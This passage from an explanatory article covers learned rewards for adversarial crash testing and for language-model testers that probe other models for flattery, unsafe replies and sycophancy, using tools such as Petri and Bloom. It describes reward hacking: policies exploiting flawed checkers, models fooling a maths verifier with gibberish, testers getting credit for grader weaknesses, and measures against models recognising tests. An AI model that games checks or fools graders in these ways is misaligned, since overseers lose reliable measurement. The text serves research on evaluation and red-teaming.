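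Their remedy, IMPEC, ranks whole runs instead of comparing random pairs. It picks the run whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, and a person compares that run with those already on the list until its place is clear. IMPEC then derives further preferences from the order, so if A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to compare A with C.

In a grid world with lava, the average return rose from 8.70 with random pairs to 17.65 with IMPEC. Most of the difference came from how often the model learned the wrong goal. In a separate test, this happened in 6 of 25 runs with the standard method and 2 of 25 with IMPEC, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC, five times as many as IMPEC used in total. Chen and colleagues kept labelling mistakes rare and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to them. One wrong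 comparison can put a run in the wrong place, which makes every preference derived from that place wrong too.

### Reasons and ties

More recent methods add information that an ordinary comparison lacks. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, had simulated robots handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. A standard reward model ranked 98% of pairs correctly with those colours and 54% after the researchers swapped them. When the model worked from camera images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, well below chance, so it was ranking by colour.

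ReCouPLe attaches a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. Training then requires the part of the score along that direction to explain the preference, and the rest of the score to be about equal for both runs. With swapped colours, accuracy rose to 82% without images and 71% from images. Without images, it was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. The data also included a second task in which the larger cube was blue, but a standard model trained on both tasks reached only 60% without images and 17% from images. All of the reasons were synthetic, and people's real explanations would be messier.

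*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theoretical result that, in a simplified model of preference learning, reliance on a misleading feature persists even with unlimited data, because it comes from the distribution of the examples and not their number. A million more left-lane-change crashes at 30 metres per second would therefore not correct the speed model. The paper instead adds *ties*, pairs of equally good examples that differ only in the misleading feature, to the training data.

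Each side of a tie counts as the winner half the time, which gives the loss

loss = −½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

where m is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero. Take a tie between two left-lane-change crashes, one at 30 metres per second and one at 20. The direction model scores them equally and has a loss of 0.69. The speed model puts them two points apart and has a loss of 1.13, so training now has a reason to reduce its dependence on speed. A tie that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest m, or use a costlier estimate of each tie's effect, and found that either method needed fewer ties than random selection for a similar improvement.

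A tester could make such ties for driving by replaying a recorded crash with every car slower, then checking that the cars still collide and the tested car is still at fault. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write some pairs of texts that differ only in quality and others that differ only in a misleading feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the features that reflect quality from the misleading ones inside the reward model.

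Reasons look like a better fit for crash testing than ties, because the tester only has to know what makes a crash count as the failure, which is already in the definition of the failure type. Making a tie requires knowing which feature is misleading, and perhaps nobody suspects speed.

### Crashes unlike any in the data

A reward model can also use the right feature and still fail. Suppose it gives 2 points for each metre per second of the tested car's leftward speed at impact. In the training data, cars changing lanes to the left move sideways at about 0.9 metres per second, so a typical left-lane-change crash scores 1.8 and other crashes score about 0. If the adversary instead rams the tested car and pushes it left at 4 metres per second, the crash scores 8. The training examples included no ramming, so the model extrapolates from other crashes.

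*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily a reward learned by a success classifier can be misspecified. A robot arm was trained to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf, using camera images as input. Each task had 80 example images of success, and the reward was the classifier's log-probability of success. With a fixed classifier, the robot never succeeded at any task, because training led it to images that the classifier wrongly labeled as successes.

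They tried two repairs. One was to pause at regular intervals and ask a person to label the state with the highest predicted chance of success since the last question. This worked better than the common alternative of asking about the most uncertain state. A policy exploits false positives, which by definition have high scores. The other repair, an existing method called VICE, automatically treats the states the robot visits as negatives. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

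| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

So few labels were enough partly because a person can tell at a glance whether a mug is on a coaster, but fault in a crash takes longer to judge. VICE also needs care once the adversary starts to succeed, because it then automatically labels real left-lane-change crashes as negatives.

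### Over-optimisation

Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments, published in 2023, that measured this in language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

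Some flawed rewards don't produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output, which does no harm when the reward is used to choose the best of several outputs. Errors do damage when they favor particular behavior. In *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), a fifth of the preferences used to train a reward model favored hedging words, and the rest favored following instructions. Policies trained on that model first improved at their task, then got worse as they hedged more. There was some decline even when only a tenth of the preferences favored hedging.

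A rising success rate doesn't rule the problem out either. In the robot-drawer experiments in the previous section, success and wrong-drawer failures rose together. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the rise in those failures. When training was restricted to choosing among 24 fixed noise patterns for the robot's policy, one algorithm favoured the highest scores so strongly that wrong-drawer failures replaced successes.

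Researchers still disagree about how often a checker can be wrong before training suffers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes both positions. Some studies of language models find that a checker can be wrong up to 20% of the time with almost no loss of performance, and that any cheating was already present in the original model. Others find that training amplifies cheating. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the outcome depends on whether the errors are systematic, whether the policy is likely to stumble on an exploitable one, and other factors such as the length of training.

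Adversaries may tolerate less random error than those language models, because the unwanted crash is often much easier to cause. In the two-crash example, suppose a checker should give 1 for a left crash and 0 for a right one, but gets each wrong at random 20% of the time. Trying for the left crash, which works in 20% of runs, earns an average reward of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Trying for the right crash, which works in 90% of runs, earns 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The adversary therefore tries for the right crash, even though the checker has no systematic bias.

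### The repair loop

The obvious repair is to let the adversary find the reward's mistakes and then correct them:

1. Train the adversary on the current reward.
2. Run it a few hundred times and set aside the crashes with the highest learned reward, plus a random sample of the others.
3. Ask people to label the type of each crash and who was at fault. They should not know its score or which reward produced it, and they should not rely on the code that defined the original reward, or its mistakes will return as labels.
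4. Add the wrongly rewarded crashes as negatives and the correctly rewarded ones as positives, and keep all the earlier examples.
5. Refit the reward model.
6. Train the adversary again, and repeat until the share of intended crashes, as judged by people, stops rising.

In the speed example, the first round would find the right-lane-change crash at 35 metres per second. Once that crash is added as a negative, the pure speed model no longer fits the data, but a model with a = 2 and b = 0.2 does. It assigns a reward of 8 to the left-lane-change crash at 30 metres per second, 7 to the new negative, and only 6 to a left-lane-change crash at 20 metres per second. The adversary would still earn more from a fast right-lane-change crash than from a slow left-lane-change crash, so the loop needs another round.

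In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a similar loop for four rounds on small language models, with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gap between the learned and gold rewards shrank each round, but only slightly after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the data from every round and restarting the policy from its original state each time worked best. A policy that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered.

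Tien and colleagues repeated their loop 50 times, adding ten new runs from the latest policy each round, but the policy still performed badly. This may be partly because they kept training the same policy and reward model throughout. That can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues also kept training the same policy, and their robots learned all three tasks.

The loop requires a lot of labeling and training. With 100 labels per round for each of three failure types, four rounds need 1,200 labels, or 40 hours of work at two minutes per video. If each round repeats AED's 10 million training steps for each type, four rounds take 120 million steps, not counting repeats with different random seeds. Mistakes also take time to find and correct. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal that led its models to mention goblins and other creatures too often. OpenAI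 removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

The loop can also stall because high-scoring crashes show what the model wrongly rewards but not what it wrongly ignores. If the model gives slow left-lane-change crashes a low score, the adversary stops causing them, so nobody can label them. Crashes from the other adversaries can partly fill this gap. Similarly, if the adversary stops causing the intended crash at all, every new label is negative, and the model learns more about what to avoid but nothing new about what to reward.

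More labels won't help if the model lacks the information that the labels depend on, as with the hidden food, or if the labellers all make the same mistake. For example, if they all blame whichever car hit the other from behind, the loop will settle on that rule, however many rounds it runs.

### Keeping coded rules beside the learned reward

A tester doesn't have to choose between code and examples, because they tend to fail on different crashes:

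| Crash | Coded rule | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast right lane change | Excludes it, because direction is easy to compute | May reward it, if the left-lane-change examples were fast |
| Adversary shoves the tested car left | Excludes it, if the rule checks that the car was already moving left before contact | May reward it, because it has seen nothing similar |
| Gentle cut-in that leaves no time to brake | Allows it, if steering and braking stay within the limits | Can exclude it, given enough examples |
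| Slow drift into an occupied lane | Excludes it wrongly, if the drift is below the threshold | Can reward it, given enough examples |

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured a similar trade-off in checkers that mark answers to mathematics problems. Rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, usually because of unfamiliar formatting. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

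The researchers then trained the language model specifically for checking. It now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, but it was a worse source of reward because the model in training learned to fool it. The best average score fell to 55.6%. Some checkers accepted answers made of empty characters or gibberish.

Huang and colleagues accept an answer if either checker does. For an adversary, requiring both is usually safer. Suppose a coded rule passes 86% of intended crashes and 1% of unwanted ones, a learned reward passes 90% and 10%, and their errors are independent. Requiring both passes 77% of the intended crashes and only 0.1% of the unwanted ones. Accepting either passes 99% and 11%. Real errors will overlap, particularly if someone labelled the examples with the same criteria the code uses, so the benefit of requiring both would be smaller.

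A strict rule can also remove the reward for successful attempts. Luo and colleagues tried setting the reward to zero whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction hadn't named. This failed on the drawer task, because robots that opened the right drawer often nudged the others. The rule was too broad, like the STARS penalty for every lane change. The researchers succeeded by returning the other objects to their starting positions in the simulator and scoring the new pictures with the same reward model. In the block-stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, this method eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

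## Language models that test other language models

Developers also use language models to look for bad behaviour in other language models. One model, the *tester*, acts as the adversary and talks to the tested model, trying to elicit one named behaviour, such as flattery. Another model, the *grader*, reads the reply and judges whether the behaviour occurred. This judgement replaces the crash as the basis for the reward. The grader works from written criteria, and if they are loosely worded, the tester can be rewarded for the wrong reply, the same problem that loose code causes with crashes.

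Flattery here means praise that a piece of work doesn't deserve. The tester shows the tested model a dull short story and correctly says that the second scene is the best part. The tested model might reply "What a brilliant, original story", which is flattery. "Thank you for sharing this, but the ending doesn't work" is only polite, and "You're right, the second scene is the best" is correct agreement. A grader asked whether the reply is warm towards the user could answer yes to all three.

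Even a grader that classifies every reply correctly can reward the wrong one, because the reward is often the probability the grader gives to "yes", not its final answer. Suppose this probability is 0.95 for undeserved praise, 0.30 for correct agreement and 0.01 for anything else. The grader makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 0.5. But if the tester can elicit undeserved praise in 20% of conversations and correct agreement in all of them, its average reward is about 0.20 for attempting praise and 0.30 for attempting agreement. The tester therefore settles on agreement, just as the driving adversary settled on right-lane-change crashes.

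### A separate question for each goal

Early testers trained by reinforcement learning usually had one general reward, a classifier's score for how toxic or unsafe the reply was. They tended to find one message that worked and repeat it with small changes. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave the tester thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no question (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*). For the goal of persuading the user to exercise daily, the question is whether the text urges daily exercise. One language model writes the goals and questions, and another answers the questions. They call the probability of "yes" a *rule-based reward*.

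A criterion can be too broad even when the goal is specific. The instructions for writing criteria require precise ones, but one of their examples pairs the goal of getting a particular politician's address with the criterion "gives an address", which any address would satisfy, including an invented one.

The full reward multiplies four terms:

R = success × similarity × diversity × length

The grader determines *success*. *Similarity* measures how close the tester's message is to an example written for that goal, which discourages the tester from using the same message for every goal. *Diversity* is higher when an attempt differs from the most similar earlier attempt at the same goal. One version of this term removes the part of each message's numerical representation that reflects the goal, so only changes of style count. The *length* term penalises long messages, because testers had raised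 their diversity by adding arbitrary text. Multiplying the terms stops the tester from sacrificing one to raise the others.

Beutel and colleagues used this reward for two tasks. In one, the tester tried to make GPT-4 Turbo do something irrelevant to the user's request, such as recommending exercise. No general classifier can grade this, because a reply that is wrong for one user may be what another asked for, so they measured success only by the specific question. Trained testers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained one.

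In the other task, the tester tried to elicit unsafe replies. A general classifier did exist for this task, so the success term was the average of the classifier's score and the score from the specific question. The table shows the results for different rewards. Variety is 0 if all the messages are alike.

| Tester's reward | Flagged by general classifier | Met the specific goal | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
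| General score only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| General score plus a novelty bonus | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| General and specific scores, with similarity | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| The same, with diversity | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| The same, with diversity of style only | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

The new rewards made the messages more varied and modestly reduced general success, but the tester seldom followed its instructions. Beutel and colleagues report that it mostly optimised the general score and largely failed to address the specific question.

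Averaging the two scores helps to explain this. A reply that the classifier flags but that misses the goal receives about 0.5, half the full reward. At a success rate of 96%, the expected reward is 0.48 per attempt, so pursuing the specific goal would yield more only if it worked more than 48% of the time. This calculation ignores the other three terms. Beutel and colleagues mention the option of multiplying the two scores, which would remove the partial credit but might make training harder, since most early attempts would receive almost no reward.

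The fall from 15% to 3% with the diversity term is harder to explain. The similarity term applied only to the first attempt at each goal, so later attempts may have drifted away from it. In a separate comparison, with one training run per setting, the similarity term increased variety more than the specific question did.

### Testers trained on written criteria

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained testers that accept any behaviour someone can describe. The description consists of a question R and a wanted answer a. If the tested model replies with y, the reward is

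ln p(a | R, y)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the grader gives to the wanted answer. The logarithm can make an easy neighbour more attractive, as it did with the driving classifier. In the flattery example, trying for undeserved praise would average −3.7 and trying for correct agreement −1.2.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues took common misconceptions from a public benchmark and asked the grader whether the reply supported each one. The testers chose the best of 25 candidate messages for each misconception and succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions. They succeeded for 81% of a set of abnormal behaviours described in a psychiatric manual.

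One published example shows how much the result depends on the question used to judge a reply. The misconception was that a vampire's bite turns you into a vampire. The tester wrote a first-person passage about having been bitten, and the tested model played along, explaining that vampire saliva contains an enzyme that alters DNA. If the question is whether the reply supports the claim, "yes" is a fair answer. But playing along with a horror story is different from stating the claim as fact, and an engineer trying to reduce factual errors would learn little from this example. Asking whether the reply presents the claim as true in the real world would probably exclude it.

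Some of Li's co-authors work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. 3Blue1Brown's short profile *Transluce* describes later work there that trains testers using a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet written criteria. This should help with rare behaviours, but it can't help if the criteria also fit a different behaviour.

### Testers that follow instructions

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tests models using a general-purpose model, called the auditor, that has had no reward training for the task. A person writes a short description of a scenario, the auditor acts it out with the tested model, and a judge model scores the conversation on 36 dimensions. Without that training, the auditor can't gradually drift towards an easier behaviour, but it can still cause the failure itself.

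Some early auditors pressured the tested model into behaviour that mattered only if it arose unprompted. In one set of tests, Anthropic meant to test whether a model that found evidence of wrongdoing would report it on its own initiative. The auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, which tested whether the model followed instructions instead. This resembles an ineffective accident in driving. Clearer instructions to the auditor reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

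The judge also had trouble separating behaviours. It sometimes scored a conversation as misaligned when its instructions explicitly excluded that case, apparently because of some other issue in the conversation. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" let the judge score such issues separately, and sometimes made the main score more accurate. Anthropic describes the evidence as anecdotal, but the remedy makes sense. The softmax reward for crashes worked for a similar reason, because right-lane-change crashes had their own category.

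Scores also depended on the judge. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's own models lower misalignment scores than other judges did. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool from Anthropic, measures one named behaviour at a time. A model reads a definition of the behaviour, invents many scenarios that might elicit it, and acts them out. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a success. The judge can also score how realistic and valid each test was, so researchers can discard the bad ones.

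Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Overall agreement was good, but the conversations covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each. A judge could therefore confuse flattery with politeness every time and still show good overall agreement. Some of the few large disagreements came from different readings of borderline behaviour.

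They also instructed models to show one of ten quirks, including flattery, deference to users and emotional bonding, and checked whether Bloom scored them higher than ordinary models. It did for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is reassuring, but ordinary models are mostly easy to tell apart from models with a quirk. A harder test would be to run the flattery evaluation on the models with the other nine quirks and see how often the judge reported flattery. Repeating this for every quirk would produce a table of intended and obtained types, like the one for crashes in the first section.

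Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to stop models from recognising that they are being tested.

### What graders mistake for sycophancy

The best measurements of mistaking one behaviour for another concern *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Behaviours that resemble it include empathy, correct agreement and a justified change of mind.

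Sycophantic agreement can be impossible to distinguish from correct agreement by reading the reply alone. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been correct, so a grader has to know the answer to tell the cases apart. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement look nearly the same in a model's early layers but become almost perfectly separable in the middle layers. A grader with access to the middle layers might use this difference, though most of the evidence comes from arithmetic and simple facts.

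Warmth causes a similar problem. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), questionnaire ratings of "uncritical agreement" rose with ratings of empathy and agreeableness. The paper's explanation is that whether agreement is appropriate depends on context.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a test ignores these distinctions. They repeated part of SycEval, a 2025 test that disputes a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy. SycEval reports changes from wrong to right separately but includes them in its total. The test flagged 93 of 400 conversations with GPT-4o as the grader, and 40 with Gemini 3.8 Flash grading the same replies. Only 29 conversations were flagged by both graders.

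Pulipaka and colleagues' own judge, which reads the whole conversation, cleared 20 of those 40. They checked all 20 by hand and found that the model had corrected a mistake in nine. In the other 11, it had rephrased a correct answer, and the grader had marked the new version wrong. Better criteria would fix the first group, but the second needs a better grader because the criteria were already clear.

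They then used the method of another test, SYCON Bench, to score 55 conversations in which the user supplies good evidence and the model ought to change its mind. The method recorded a change of side in 25 of them (45%). It counts every such change against the model, so a model could improve its score by ignoring evidence.

*FIGS* scores sycophancy separately from how well a model responds to what users say about their feelings and choices. When the researchers instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond well to users' feelings and choices rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A single score would have hidden this tradeoff. If a tester's reward counted kindness as sycophancy, developers who trained the model on the results could also make it colder.

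On held-out conversations, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for the other score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using the judge as a training reward, because a model would learn to satisfy their rules as the judge applies them. Beutel and colleagues had already warned that a trained tester can get credit for finding a weakness in the grader rather than in the tested model. They had some anecdotal evidence that narrower questions make this less common.

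### Near misses without a simulator

Testers of language models can borrow hard negatives from driving. The 55 conversations with good evidence are one example, since a grader that checks only for a change of mind will fail on them. The counterpart to mirroring a crash from left to right is to keep the reply the same and change whether it is deserved, for instance by attaching identical praise to a weak story and a strong one. A grader that relies on tone will give both the same score.

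Labels are much less reliable for language models than in driving simulation, where the simulator records which way the car moved. No variable records whether a story deserves praise. Driving rules such as RSS can assign blame badly, but they apply the same formula every time, and an engineer can inspect it. The closest equivalent for language models is mathematics questions with known answers, but even there a grader rejected correct replies because of their wording.

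Human labellers don't fully agree with each other either. In *FIGS*, their agreement was about 0.6 on both scores, slightly below the judge's agreement with the human labels. Where people disagree about whether a reply is flattery, collecting more labels will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't settle it. The tester's designers have to decide which interpretation they want and write it into the question.

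They also need to check for both false alarms and misses by the grader. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, had three people label some runs that its automatic evaluator had flagged as harmful and some that it had cleared. It also broke down the false alarms by criterion and severity. For a narrow reward, it would be most useful to sort them by what the reply actually was. If 20 false alarms are all cases of correct agreement, the question needs to change, but if they are unrelated, that suggests the grader is weak.

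Changing the question is easier than retraining a driving reward, because the researcher can rewrite the question in a minute and regrade every saved conversation the same day. But the researcher would still have to retrain any tester that was trained on the old question.
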